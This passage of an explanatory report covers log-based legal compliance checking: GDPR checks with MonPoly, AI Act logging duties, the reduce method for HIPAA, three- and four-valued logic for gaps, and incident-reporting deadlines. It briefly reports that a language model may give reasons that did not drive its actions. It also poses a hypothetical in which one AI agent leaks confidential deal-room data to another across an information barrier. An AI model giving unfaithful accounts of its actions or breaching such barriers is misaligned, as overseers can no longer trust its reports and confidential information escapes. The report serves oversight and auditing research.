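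Errors in the rules also have more serious effects in enforcement than in an audit. Hublet and colleagues found that the earlier formula for the right to object let a company override a person's objection by claiming the same legal ground again. An audit using that formula would miss a violation that somebody might still find by other means, while an enforcer using it would let the company go on using the data. A formula that is too strict could cause an enforcer to block lawful work or permanently delete data.

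Researchers have begun to build enforcers for AI agents. *Maris* (2025) runs MonPoly inside systems of several cooperating agents and intervenes when an action would break a privacy rule. FORGE, the system in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), checks each action before it takes effect. Its rule language has no built-in notion of time, so anyone who wants a deadline or a rate limit has to track timestamps separately.

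An AI developer could connect an enforcer to the system that publishes its models to block any release that lacks an evaluation of the current version. The enforcer could not block a serious incident, because the company does not decide when one happens. At most, the enforcer could send a notice afterwards.

### When to use each check

A design check is most useful when software controls the process. If the software follows a fully compliant model, every run will comply, and Governatori suggests that the company may need no monitoring or audit. The company still needs both if people can skip steps. A design check also suits acts that are rare and hard to undo. A developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them, so an audit a month later would find a missing evaluation too late. Having the system block the release is safer still, provided that the rule depends on facts the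 system records reliably and not on a judgement predicate.

A log check is the better choice when events arrive in an unplanned order, as during an incident, or when the company has no process model. A company that needs both checks can use one set of rules, because Regorous can replay a log event by event, just as it steps through a planned run. The design and the audit then use the same interpretation of the law, although somebody must still annotate the logged events with their effects.

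## Turning log entries into legal facts

MonPoly's formulas use predicates such as access_request and grant_access, so the log has to use them too. Ordinary logs rarely do, because programmers design them to find faults and track work. A web shop's log might show that a customer clicked "purchase" at 14:02 but not record the shop's legal ground for using the customer's address. Arfelt and colleagues point out that the click itself establishes that ground, because the shop needs the address to ship the goods. Somebody who knows both the shop and the law can therefore label the entry with the legal category it falls under. Labelling recorded events this way is called legal typing.

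Their method starts by identifying which logs exist. People who know the business, the software and, if necessary, the GDPR then decide which legal action, if any, each type of log entry represents. A script applies these decisions to the whole log, and MonPoly checks the result. In *GDPR Modelling for Log-Based Compliance Checking*, De Montety, Antignac and Slim (2019) proposed a similar approach for older systems not designed with data protection in mind. They wrote a core part of the GDPR in Prolog, keeping it close to the legal wording so that a data protection officer could read it, but they built only a proof of concept.

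### The grant-foundation study

Arfelt and colleagues tried their method on a log from the Dreyer Foundation, which gives grants to projects that develop the legal and architectural professions. A caseworker screens each application, two to four reviewers assess it, and the board decides. Successful applicants receive payments until the grant period ends. The foundation's case-management software recorded 12,151 events for 587 applications between December 2013 and June 2015. The researchers mapped the entries as follows:

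| Log entry | Legal action | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Application received | Applicant consents to the use of the application | Nobody can submit the form without ticking a consent box |
| Review, and several other steps | Foundation uses the application | Staff or reviewers have to read it |
| Approve | Foundation gains a legal ground for using the account number | It needs the number to pay the grant |
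| Payout | Foundation uses the account number | It makes a payment |
| Retract application | Applicant requests deletion | The foundation no longer has a purpose for the data |
| Notify (rejected) | Foundation deletes the application | It does this after informing the applicant |
| Complete | Foundation deletes the application and account number | It has no remaining purpose for the data |
| Round ends, and several other steps | None | The step does not use personal data |

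Application 63, for example, arrived on 8 January 2014, which counts as consent. Each of the four reviews that followed in March counts as a use of the application. The approval on 16 April gave the foundation a legal ground for using the account number, which it first used for a payment on 26 June. The case closed on 3 May 2015, which counts as deletion. Every use came after the consent or legal ground it needed.

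The researchers also had to supply facts that the log lacked. It didn't identify the applicants, so they used the application number to stand for the person, since each application had exactly one applicant. It also didn't record which data staff used at each step, so they inferred this from the nature of the step.

MonPoly processed the translated log almost instantly and found 17 violations:

| Rule | Violations | What happened |
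|---|---|---|
| Use data only with consent or another legal ground (Article 6) | 8 | Seven applicants submitted an account number before approval. In one case, the foundation paid a grant although the log contained no decision on the application |
| Delete data on request (Article 17) | 8 | Applicants withdrew soon after applying, but the foundation never deleted their applications |
| Do not use deleted data (Article 17) | 1 | Staff recorded the last payment after marking the application complete |

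The log predates the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018, so the foundation did not break that law. The eight undeleted applications are the study's clearest example of what the method can find. Arfelt and colleagues conclude that the foundation had no process for deleting data it no longer needed.

The Article 6 violations depend more on the mapping. Article 6 allows a company to use data for steps that a person requests before entering into a contract. A lawyer could argue that applicants who send their account number early are requesting such a step, the preparation of a grant agreement. If the researchers had accepted this argument and treated the legal ground as starting at "Application received", they would have found none of the eight violations. One of the eight is a payment without a recorded decision, which the foundation's board would surely want to know about.

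Arfelt and colleagues write that, read literally, the GDPR makes even inconsequential mistakes violations, so there were no false positives. This seems too strong. If staff made the last payment on time and only recorded it late, the foundation did not use deleted data. The mapping can also hide violations. It treats "Complete" as a deletion because the foundation had no further purpose for the data, but that only shows that the foundation should have deleted the data. If the foundation kept every completed file, the check would still find no violation.

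The log had no entries that the researchers could map to access requests or to sharing data with other organisations, so they could not check the right of access or the duty to tell those organisations about a deletion. MonPoly would report no violations of either rule, but only because the events that trigger them never appear in the log.

The formula for the right to object requires a legal ground before any use of data, and these formulas don't count consent as one. Since the foundation relied on consent to read applications, this formula would have made MonPoly flag every review. The 17 violations include none of this kind, so the researchers presumably left the formula out.

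A mapping also needs dates, as rules do. If the foundation had removed the consent box from its form in 2014, "Application received" would have had a different legal meaning from then on, although the entries would have looked the same.

### What the AI Act requires companies to record

Experts would have less to infer if the law required companies to record legally relevant events. The AI Act has three main provisions on logs:

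| Provision | Who owes the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Provider | Design the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| Article 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months |
| Article 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for the same minimum period |

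Other EU or national laws, especially on data protection, can change the six-month minimum. All three provisions cover only high-risk systems, so none applies before December 2027.

According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, Article 12 requires that a system be able to record events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, helping the provider monitor the system after its release, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, where logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The list omits inputs that did not lead to a match, so an auditor could not use the required entries to find out how often the system missed someone it should have matched.

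Six months can also be too short for a check that depends on old entries. The foundation approved application 63 in April 2014 and last used the account number in May 2015. If it had deleted log entries after six months, the approval would have been missing by then, and MonPoly would have reported the final use as a violation. For systems that the AI Office supervises, the power to impose a fine lasts five years, so a company that keeps logs for only the minimum six months could delete the evidence long before that power expires. A company that wants to run such checks should keep each entry at least until the case has closed.

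These articles cover high-risk systems, so they do not by themselves provide a record of how a developer trained or tested a general-purpose model. If a start-up builds a recruitment tool on such a model, Article 12 applies to the tool. The tool's log might show how it ranked each applicant, but not which safety tests the laboratory ran on the model a year earlier. *Record-Keeping*, aai-institute's engineering guide to Article 12, recommends tracking experiments and versions of the training data. That would help trace a fault to its source, but the guide is also about high-risk systems. Someone checking a general-purpose model will have to rely on the documentation that Chapter V requires and any other records the developer chose to keep.

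ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft international standard on AI logging numbered ISO/IEC 24970, may make the logging duty more specific. It sets out three categories of events that should trigger a log entry: normal operation (such as software errors and user requests), automated monitoring (such as signs of an attack or a change in the model's behaviour) and human oversight. These are mostly technical events, so somebody would still have to decide whether a change in behaviour amounts to a risk under the Act. The draft's introduction likewise says that logs can help with compliance if they are "reliably mapped to relevant regulatory or organizational requirements". The draft also covers logging during model development, so a developer of general-purpose models could adopt it voluntarily.

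National standards bodies voted on that draft between November 2025 and February 2026. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported on 5 June that the standard was still at the final-draft stage. A European companion, prEN 18229-1, was at an earlier stage and open for comment. According to Smith, the international standard supplies the technical specification, while the European one links it to the Act and can give companies that follow it a presumption of conformity. VDE's *A look into draft standards for AI system logging* says the European draft covers how to identify the events to record, what deployers need for monitoring, and the special rules for remote biometric identification.

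### Janssen's criterion

Even a complete and unaltered log may lack the facts needed to answer a legal question. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, proposes a criterion for when a log is insufficient. It applies to yes-or-no questions about particular events, such as whether an agent had permission when it acted, and not to broader judgements, such as whether a system is fair. To answer a yes-or-no question from the log, the log must record both the legal category of the events and the relation between them that the answer depends on. The relation might be that one document derives from another, or that a permission was still valid when an agent used it.

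The reasoning is that if two situations with different answers could leave exactly the same record, nobody can tell from the record which one occurred. Janssen applies this to a bare log, which lists each action, its time and whether the system permitted it:

| Question | What the bare log lacks |
|---|---|
| Did protected data leave the company's systems? | The type of data, and whether the channel led outside |
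| Could a person have intervened? | Who had the authority to stop the agent, and how much time they had |
| Did an information barrier hold? | Which side of the barrier the source and recipient were on, and whether the information came from that source |
| Was an agent's delegated authority valid? | When somebody granted or revoked the authority, and what it covered |

The information barrier is the most developed example. A company has two AI agents. Agent A may read files in a deal room, which contains confidential information that could move a share price. Agent B may send messages to the trading desk. The barrier exists to stop information from the deal room reaching the traders. Suppose the log has these two lines:

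| Time | Agent | Action | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | A | Reads file 7 | Yes |
| 10:09 | B | Sends message 31 to the trading desk | Yes |

In one version, A summarised the file for B, and B included the summary in the message. In another, B wrote the message from public news and had no contact with A. Only the first breaches the barrier, but both produce the same two log entries. A program that checks each action separately would find nothing wrong in either case, because the system permitted both actions.

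Now suppose the log also records that message 31 derives from a note by A, which derives from file 7. This shows where the message came from, but file 7 might be just a meeting schedule. If the log instead labels file 7 as confidential and the trading desk as a prohibited recipient, but doesn't record where the message came from, the auditor can suspect a breach but not prove it. With both the labels and the derivation, a program can follow the links from the message back to the file and report a breach.

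Recording the derivation is the hard part. Janssen concedes that the method misses information that passes through a model's internal state, through a summary that doesn't record its sources, or through a person who reads one screen and types on another. If an agent reads both the file and the news before writing, it may be impossible to tell which one it used. A program could treat everything the agent writes after opening the file as derived from it, but that would raise many false alarms.

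A stricter definition of the barrier would require B's messages to stay the same whatever the deal room contains. An auditor can't establish this from the log of a single run, because it depends on what B would have written if the files had been different. The auditor could rerun the agents with other files, but language models can give different answers to identical inputs, so a different message would not prove a leak.

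The criterion is close to a truism, since nobody can read a fact from a record that neither contains nor implies it, but it is a useful checklist for deciding what to log. The claim that a record always needs both features seems too strong, because Janssen's own planned experiment allows for questions that depend on typing alone.

The typing can also be added after the log is recorded. The Dreyer log contained no legal labels, but Arfelt and colleagues could add them later because every submitted form included the same consent. Janssen's wording allows this, since the record may carry the two features in a "functionally equivalent form". But nobody could label B's messages this way, because some might contain confidential information and others not. A later mapping works only if all entries of one type have the same legal meaning, or if each entry has enough detail to tell them apart.

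Janssen plans to test the criterion by asking three panels of experts the same questions about the same cases. The first panel would see a bare log, the second would also see how the items derive from one another, and the third would see the legal labels as well. If the first panel did as well as the third, the criterion would be false or trivial. As of July 2026, Janssen had not yet recruited the participants. Adding a fourth panel with a bare log and a mapping table would make the test more informative, because it would show how much experts can reconstruct afterwards.

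Janssen also argues that a bare log may satisfy Article 12 and still be useless as evidence that people could oversee a system, as Article 14 requires. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that, where people and AI work together on high-risk tasks, logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls don't even satisfy Article 12, because they don't record who delegated a task or whether anyone exercised oversight. Article 12 gives this view some support, because it requires logs to help deployers monitor the system. But it doesn't specify which events are relevant to that purpose, so the question remains open until a standard, an authority or a court settles it.

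### Decisions spread over several agents

Arfelt and colleagues could follow application 63 because every entry carried the application's number. Logs of AI agents may lack such a number. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes a working system that checks customers' identities for a US consumer-credit product. One agent directs several others, which verify documents, retrieve credit data and apply the lender's policies. The system logged every tool call, but an internal audit found that nobody could match the calls to customers' cases. This was a legal problem because US lenders that refuse credit must give reasons that accurately describe the factors they considered.

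The team solved this by requiring every tool call to carry a case number, which meant changing each tool's interface. An auditor can then collect all the calls for one case, provided no call bypasses the system or carries the wrong number. The auditor still needs to know which results influenced the decision. If one agent retrieves five documents and a second bases its recommendation on two of them, a list of all five doesn't show which two the second agent used. Guda and colleagues therefore recorded the messages between agents as well as the calls to the models.

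The audit also found that the agents had been using an outdated policy and asking customers for checks that were no longer needed. An entry such as "policy consulted" would not have revealed this. The system now records the version of the policy and when an agent retrieved it, so an auditor can compare the entry with the dates each version was in force. In Janssen's terms, the version and the dates supply the relation on which the answer depends.

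Solozobov (2026) argues in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* that each agent may keep its own log in its own format, and that the reason it had permission to act may exist only in a prompt that the system discards after the task. A log can then show that an agent issued a refund but not who authorised refunds or up to what amount. Asking the agent to write down its reasons only partly solves this, because a language model may give reasons that did not influence what it did. Solozobov recommends supporting these explanations with events that a program can verify, such as a check of the refund against a limit. The argument is analytical, and Solozobov did not test it on real logs.

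Sometimes the identifier that should connect the log entries does not exist when the work begins. A commit, which is a saved change to a program, gets its identifier only at the end, after several agents may have worked on it. Kainan and Hershman therefore propose creating a signed record at that point that lists every session that contributed. Their format has an optional field for the session that started another session. If an agent leaves it empty, an auditor can see that both sessions contributed but not which one delegated the work.

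The problem is greater when the agents or models belong to different companies. Solozobov notes that a company can't force the vendor of a commercial model to disclose how the model reached its output. Even simple facts can be difficult to connect. Suppose a bank rejects a job applicant after using the start-up's recruitment tool, which runs on a laboratory's model:

| Whose log | Entry |
|---|---|
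| Bank | 10:20, recruiter closes application 512 |
| Start-up | 10:14, candidate c-88 receives a score of 0.31 |
| Laboratory | 10:14, model answers request 7f3a |

To find out whether the recruiter saw the score before closing the application, an auditor has to know that application 512 and candidate c-88 refer to the same person. To find out which version of the model produced the score, the auditor also has to identify the matching request in the laboratory's log. Matching the entries by time might work for a single applicant, but not if the bank submits hundreds in the same minute.

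Articles 19 and 26(6) would require the start-up and the bank to keep the logs they control, but neither article requires them to use a common number. As the provider of a general-purpose model, the laboratory has no duty under these articles to keep its entry. The bank's contract would have to require the start-up to store the bank's application number with each score, and the start-up would have to save the model version and request number whenever the laboratory returns an answer. They would also have to agree on what the entries mean, because "closes application" could record a rejection, a withdrawal or a job offer.

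## Checking when facts are missing or need human judgement

Janssen's criterion can help a company decide what to log, but some entries will still go missing and some questions will need a person's judgement. MonPoly treats an event that isn't in the log as one that didn't happen, so a missing entry can cause a false alarm or hide a violation. Arfelt and colleagues counted the grant paid without a recorded decision as a violation, but it was a false alarm if the board had approved the grant and nobody logged the decision. If an engineer modifies a model after its last evaluation and nobody logs the change, the model's release passes the check.

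In *Runtime Verification Under Access Restrictions*, Taleb, Khoury and Hallé list several reasons why logs are incomplete. Hardware fails and connections drop. Developers often give messages the wrong severity level, so a log that keeps only serious messages may lack an event that the rule needs. Some systems deliberately skip entries when they are busy. Different events can also produce the same message, such as "open" for both opening a file and opening a network connection. If entries are numbered in sequence, a gap shows how many are missing but not what they recorded.

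A checker can safely treat a missing entry as "did not happen" only if the event can't happen without creating an entry. A release system meets this condition if it writes the entry itself and publishes nothing when the writing fails. A form filled in afterwards doesn't meet it, because a busy employee might not fill it in.

### True, false and unknown

The alternative is to give each fact one of three values: true, false or unknown. A program then needs to know how to combine them. The order of A and B makes no difference, so six rows cover every case:

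| A | B | A and B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | True |
| True | Unknown | Unknown | True |
| True | False | False | True |
| Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Unknown | False | False | Unknown |
| False | False | False | False |

The negation of an unknown fact is also unknown, but a requirement that combines several facts can sometimes be checked even when one is unknown. Suppose a release needs both an evaluation and an approval. If we know the company skipped the evaluation, the release is a violation whether or not anyone approved it, so nobody has to search for an approval. These rules come from the logician Stephen Kleene, and *Do We Need Many-Valued Logics for Incomplete Information?* notes that relational databases use them for missing data.

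The table sometimes gives "unknown" when the answer is certain. Suppose a company has to report an incident if it was deliberate, and also if it was not, but nobody knows which it was. The company has to report it either way, yet the table gives "unknown" because "deliberate or not deliberate" combines two unknown values. An auditor who relied on the table could spend a week investigating whether the incident was deliberate, even though the result would be the same.

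### The reduce method

*A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) uses these three values to check as much of a rule as the log allows and leave the rest for later. Garg, Jia and Datta developed the method for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. They separate objective predicates, which a program can decide from records, from judgement predicates, which they call subjective. For example, "Bob sent message M to Alice" is objective, while "It was feasible to answer Alice on Tuesday" is a judgement.

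A fact can be unknown for reasons other than judgement, and Garg and colleagues distinguish four kinds of gap. The examples here are from AI development:

| Kind of gap | Example | What could fill it |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement | Whether a delay was undue | A person's decision |
| Future | Whether the company will meet a deadline that has not yet passed | A later entry |
| Location | Whether the employee who approved a release was a safety officer, if another department keeps the list of roles | The other department's records |
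| Past | Whether anyone modified a model during a week for which the log is lost | A backup or another system's log |

They call the central operation reduce. It takes a rule and a log and works as follows:

1. The program finds every case in the log to which the rule applies.
2. It writes out the rule's conditions for each case. A condition about particular people, things and times is called an atom.
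3. It replaces each atom that the log settles with "true" or "false" and leaves the unknown ones as they are.
4. It simplifies the result. For example, "true and X" becomes X, and "true or X" becomes true.
5. It adds a copy of the original rule for cases that may appear later.

The output is the residual rule, the part of the rule that is still undecided. When the log grows or a person answers a question, the program applies reduce again, to the residual rule.

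One of their examples is a stricter version of the 30-day rule. If a person requests their information, somebody in the records department must answer at the earliest feasible time, and within 30 days at most. Alice requests her medical record on day 3, and the log has entries for days 1, 3 and 7. The first residual rule requires somebody in the department to send Alice her record by day 33, with no earlier answer having been feasible. On day 11, Bob from the records department sends Alice message M. The program can confirm the sender, his role and the date, which leaves these questions for an auditor:

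- Does message M contain Alice's medical record?
- Was it infeasible to answer on day 3?
- Was it infeasible to answer on day 7?

If all three answers are yes, the department has complied. If Bob sent the wrong document, the residual rule still allows somebody to send the right one by day 33, provided an earlier answer was not feasible. The list contains only days 3 and 7 because the log has no other entries between the request and Bob's reply. A careful auditor would also ask about the days in between, when the department may have had plenty of time to answer.

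Garg and colleagues proved three properties of the method:

- **Termination:** every run of reduce finishes.
- **Correctness:** however the log grows, the residual rule is true exactly when the original rule is true, and false exactly when the original is false.
- **Minimality:** the only atoms left for the current cases are ones from the original rule that the log does not settle.

The program can be correct and still report a violation later than necessary. If the auditor decides that the department could have answered Alice on day 7, no later reply can satisfy the rule. But the residual rule still allows for another reply until the log is complete up to day 33. For rules that refer only to the present and past and have no judgement predicates, Garg and colleagues proved that the next run after a violation will detect it, but only if the log is complete up to that point.

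The proof of correctness also assumes that new log entries can settle whether an unknown fact is true or false, but never change a fact that is already settled. If the hospital discovers that Alice's request really arrived on day 1, the auditor has to start again from the original rule.

### Why the rules need a restriction

A HIPAA rule may begin "for every message", but there are infinitely many possible messages, so a program that tried them all would never finish. Garg and colleagues therefore require each "for every" or "there is" to come with a condition that picks out a finite list from the records. A rule can say "for every message that the hospital sent", because the log lists those messages, but not "for every message that could embarrass a patient", because deciding which messages those are takes judgement.

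A program checks this restriction before it reads the log by working out which values it can list once it knows others. Chowdhury, Jia and colleagues illustrate this in *Temporal Mode-Checking for Runtime Monitoring of Privacy Policies* with the condition x + y ≤ a, where x, y and a are whole numbers from zero up. If x is 2 and a is 5, y must be 0, 1, 2 or 3. If x and y are known but a is not, a has infinitely many possible values, and the program has to reject a rule that depends on listing them.

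Of HIPAA's 84 clauses about disclosing health information, 81 satisfy the restriction as written. In the other three, the cases the rule covers depend on human judgement, so Garg and colleagues treat the whole part of the clause that defines those cases as a single question for a person.

### How much of HIPAA a program could decide

Written as formulas, the 84 clauses contain 881 atoms, of which 578 are judgements. On these figures a program could decide only about a third of them. But Garg and colleagues estimate that 402 of the judgements could become objective if hospitals made modest changes, such as standardising the format of messages. That would leave 176 for people. With those changes, the clauses divide as follows:

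| Share of a clause's atoms that a program could decide | Number of clauses |
|---|---|
| All | 17 |
| At least 80 percent, but not all | 24 |
| At least 50 percent, but under 80 percent | 29 |
| Some, but under 50 percent | 8 |
| None | 6 |

These figures are estimated from the text of the formulas, not from a hospital's log. People would still have to make some of the 402 converted judgements. For example, if the sender of a message has to label it "for treatment", the program can read the label, but the sender decides whether it applies and may be wrong.

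The shares also don't directly measure an auditor's workload. A clause that applies a thousand times a day counts the same as one that applies once a year, and Garg and colleagues acknowledge that they would need real data to correct for this. The workload also depends on how a clause joins its atoms. If nine atoms out of ten are true and the tenth is unknown, a person still has to judge the case when the atoms are joined by "and", but not when they are joined by "or", because a single true atom then settles it.

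Later work made the method faster and more practical. *Policy auditing over incomplete logs* (2011) describes an implementation that ran fast enough for practical use on simulated logs. A system by Chowdhury and colleagues checks events as they arrive and was up to 6.5 times as fast as a method much like reduce on HIPAA rules. But it can't handle gaps, because it assumes that every fact in the log is either true or false. A company may also want an outside firm to run the check without reading its log. *Equivalence-based Security for Querying Encrypted Databases* (Chowdhury, Garg and colleagues, 2015) describes a version of reduce that runs on encrypted logs. Encryption added 3 to 9 percent to the running time if the company knew in advance which columns the rules would compare, and 63 to 406 percent with a more flexible form of encryption.

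Another way to deal with gaps is abduction, which means inferring facts that would explain what is in the log. Chesani, De Masellis and colleagues (2016) apply it to records of business processes in *Abducing Compliance of Incomplete Event Logs*. When a log shows a release but no approval, a program using abduction could conclude that the company complied, provided an officer approved the release without recording the approval. The auditor then knows what evidence to look for. Without that evidence, the approval is only a hypothesis, and a program that accepted such hypotheses without evidence would excuse almost any failure to act.

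### An example from Article 26(5)

The deployer's duty to stop using a high-risk system depends on a judgement. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the duty applies when deployers "have reason to consider" that using the system as instructed may present a risk. They must then inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend use.

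"For every occasion on which the deployer had reason to see a risk" would break the restriction on rules, because no program can list those occasions. The encoder can start from something in the log instead. Suppose that in 2028 a hospital chain uses an AI system to decide which emergency patients doctors should see first, and monitoring software raises an alert whenever the rankings look odd. The rule for suspension could then be:

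- alert(a) IMPLIES (NOT reason_to_see_risk(a) OR suspended_after(a))

Here suspended_after(a) means that staff suspended the system within 24 hours of the alert. The Act gives no such limit, so the chain would have to justify it. The log contains 200 alerts and is known to record every suspension. Staff suspended the system within 24 hours of 120 of the alerts. The second half of the rule is true for these, which makes the whole rule true, so nobody has to judge the risk. The program leaves reviewers to decide only whether each of the other 80 alerts gave the chain reason to see a risk.

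| Alerts | Suspended within 24 hours? | Reason to see a risk? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | Yes | Nobody needs to decide | Pass |
| 70 | No | No | Pass |
| 6 | No | Yes | Violation |
| 4 | No | Reviewers cannot decide | Unknown |

The rate is 3 percent (6 out of 200) if none of the four undecided alerts was a violation and 5 percent (10 out of 200) if all four were, so the chain should report the whole range. Leaving out the undecided alerts would give about 3.1 percent (6 out of 196), and readers would not know that the true rate could be 5 percent.

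This is the rate per alert, which may be very different from the failure rate when there was a duty to act. Nobody judged whether the 120 suspensions were necessary. Assuming the four undecided alerts gave no reason to see a risk, the chain failed in 6 of 126 cases, or about 5 percent, if all the suspensions were necessary. If none was, it failed in all six cases where there was a duty. A company could therefore improve its rate per alert by suspending the system after trivial alerts while ignoring serious ones. To detect this, reviewers would also have to judge a sample of the suspensions.

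The duty to inform needs its own rule, and a suspension does not satisfy it. If the chain suspended the system but told nobody, someone still has to decide whether there was reason to see a risk. Neither rule would catch a risk that produced no alert, such as one that a nurse described in an email. (A similar difficulty arises over when a developer "becomes aware" of an incident.)

If staff could stop using the system without logging it, the program could not assume that the 80 suspensions missing from the log never happened. Each residual rule would then contain both parts, and reviewers could clear an alert by finding either no reason to see a risk or evidence that staff had stopped in time.

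### Four ways to handle vague terms

A program can help more with some vague terms than with others. Lawniczak's experiments on the AI Act left vague terms out. Delay can be judged on a scale, since a longer delay is harder to justify if everything else is equal, but there is often no such scale for "appropriate". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, deployers must take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to use a system in line with its instructions. Whether training, a second reviewer or an automatic lock is appropriate depends on the system and on what could go wrong.

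**Fixing a number** takes little work, gives the same answer every time and lets staff know in advance what they have to do. Arfelt and colleagues took their 30-day limit for erasure from Recital 59 of the GDPR, part of the law's explanatory introduction, which they quote as allowing "at most one month". But a maximum does not define undue delay. Converting a month to 30 days can also cause a false alarm, because a month that starts on 1 July ends 31 days later.

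Laws seldom specify the number. Chowdhury and colleagues found that only 7 of the 84 HIPAA clauses require comparing dates, for example to check a deadline. Violating one of those 7 cost Cignet Health, a Maryland company, $1.3 million.

With three truth values, an encoder can set two limits. For the duty to inform in Article 26(5), notice within 24 hours could count as a pass and notice after ten days as a violation, with a person reviewing anything in between. This reduces the number of cases for review without imposing a sharp boundary that the law doesn't contain. The limits can still be wrong. For example, 24 hours may be too long if the system is sending seriously ill patients to the back of the queue.

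**Asking a person** is closest to how the law works, because an authority or a court will decide a disputed case by looking at the circumstances. It is also slow, and people disagree. In Galli and colleagues' study, legal experts disagreed even about which sentences of the AI Act impose duties. For the hospital alerts, two reviewers could judge each case separately, write down their reasons, and answer "cannot decide" if necessary. If they have to choose yes or no, the four uncertain cases will be counted in the other columns, which will hide the uncertainty.

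Reviewers have fewer questions to answer if one decision can cover many log entries. In a prototype by Bichhawat, a program infers from a log the most restrictive rule that the log satisfies, and a person decides whether the rule is acceptable. The hospital chain might find that 50 of its 80 alerts came from the same harmless sensor fault and settle them together. But the inferred rule fits everything in the log, including violations. If staff routinely ignore a certain kind of serious alert, ignoring it will look like normal practice, and the reviewer has to notice that it is a violation.

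**Asking a language model** makes it practical to review every alert, including long free-text notes that no objective predicate covers. The model can also cite the passages that support its answer, which saves a reviewer time. But its answers may not be stable, as Tao and colleagues found with compliance chatbots. Newer models may be more accurate, but the company still has to test this on its own cases by having people decide some of them before seeing the model's answers. The model's evidence is also often not independent, because the company under review wrote the notes.

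A common compromise is to let the model sort the cases and have people check a sample of those it clears, but a small sample offers less protection than it seems to. Suppose the model clears 60 of the 80 alerts, and three of those 60 are violations. Reviewers who check 20 of the 60 at random would miss all three about 29 percent of the time. For a duty that protects patients, having people check all 60 would be safer.

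**Fuzzy truth values** replace true and false with numbers from 0 to 1. A delay of one day might be undue to degree 0.1 and a delay of a week to degree 0.6. In the usual version, "and" takes the lower of two values and "or" takes the higher. Fuzzy values are appealing because some cases really are borderline. In Faroldi's example of passengers distracting a bus driver, one question is permissible and two hours of harassment is not, but it seems indeterminate whether three or four questions are. Faroldi suggests that intervals could represent such cases.

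The numbers are useful for deciding which cases to review first, but less useful as verdicts. An authority has to decide whether to impose a fine, so somebody must choose a cut-off, and a cut-off of 0.5 is just another fixed number that is harder to explain to staff. A manager could also easily misread 0.6 as a probability, meaning that six courts out of ten would find the delay undue.

Faroldi's example also shows why "unknown" and "borderline" alerts need different treatment. If the hospital chain can't decide about an alert because a file is missing, finding the file may settle it. If the reviewers have every fact and still can't say whether there was "reason to consider" a risk, more evidence won't help, and they need guidance from an authority or a court. A checker should record whether each of the four undecided alerts is unknown or borderline.

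### Logs that contradict one another

Two logs can also conflict. Suppose the hospital's log records that staff suspended the system at 14:00, but the provider's log records that the system ranked patients there at 15:00. One ward may have kept using it, a clock may be wrong, or someone may have entered a suspension that never happened. The reduce method cannot mark a fact as conflicting, because it allows only true, false or unknown.

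The program could always believe one of the logs, but then the auditor would never learn of the conflict. It could mark the suspension as unknown, which is safer but puts a direct contradiction in the same category as a lack of evidence. The logician Nuel Belnap proposed a logic with a fourth value that keeps them apart:

| Evidence of a suspension | Evidence against a suspension | Value |
|---|---|---|
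| Yes | No | True |
| No | Yes | False |
| No | No | Unknown |
| Yes | Yes | Contradictory |

An auditor would normally check the contradictory cases first, because a contradictory suspension means that at least one record is wrong or has been misunderstood, while an unknown one may only mean that somebody was careless. Some conflicts resolve themselves, because entries from different machines can arrive late or in the wrong order. *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (2019) describes a monitor that treats missing entries as unknown and updates its results when they arrive.

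Taleb and colleagues list the possible versions of each uncertain log entry, which preserves more information than marking facts as unknown. Suppose a rule requires an employee to get permission before opening a file or a network connection, and the log contains the ambiguous entry "open" with no permission before it. If the program marks both acts as unknown, it loses the fact that one of them happened and can't report a violation. If it lists the two possible versions, the employee broke the rule in both, so the violation is certain.

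When the versions lead to different verdicts, Taleb and colleagues' program reports the share that leads to each one. For example, three entries with two possible readings each produce eight versions, and if the company complied in six of them, the program reports 75 percent for compliance. Taleb and colleagues treat this share as an indication of how likely compliance is. That is reasonable only if the eight versions are about equally likely, which an auditor will rarely know.

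A verdict based on an incomplete log is especially doubtful if somebody altered the log on purpose. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on detecting intruders in computer systems, identifies two formal methods for monitoring with incomplete information and notes that neither has been evaluated on manipulated audit data. A company that wants to hide a violation will delete the entries that prove it, whereas accidental deletions mostly don't depend on what the entries contain. If an authority treated every unknown as a pass, companies could benefit from losing records. Where a company had a duty to keep the missing record, the authority could instead require the company to show that it complied. Once the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs applies to deployers, a gap in their recent logs may itself be a violation.

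## Reporting safety incidents on time

Of all the duties on frontier developers, incident reporting looks most like the 30-day rule for access requests, because the law gives the company a set number of days to report an incident. A program can count the days easily, but it is much harder to establish which day to count from and whether the company had to report the incident at all.

### Deadlines for developers of models

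Four sets of rules cover incidents involving the most capable models:

| Rules | What to report | To whom | Deadline | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents and possible corrective measures | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | Not specified |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Serious incidents | The AI Office | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, up to 15 for the rest | The company becomes aware |
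| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | The Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | The company discovers the incident |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Critical safety incidents | The Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | The company determines, or reasonably believes, that an incident occurred |

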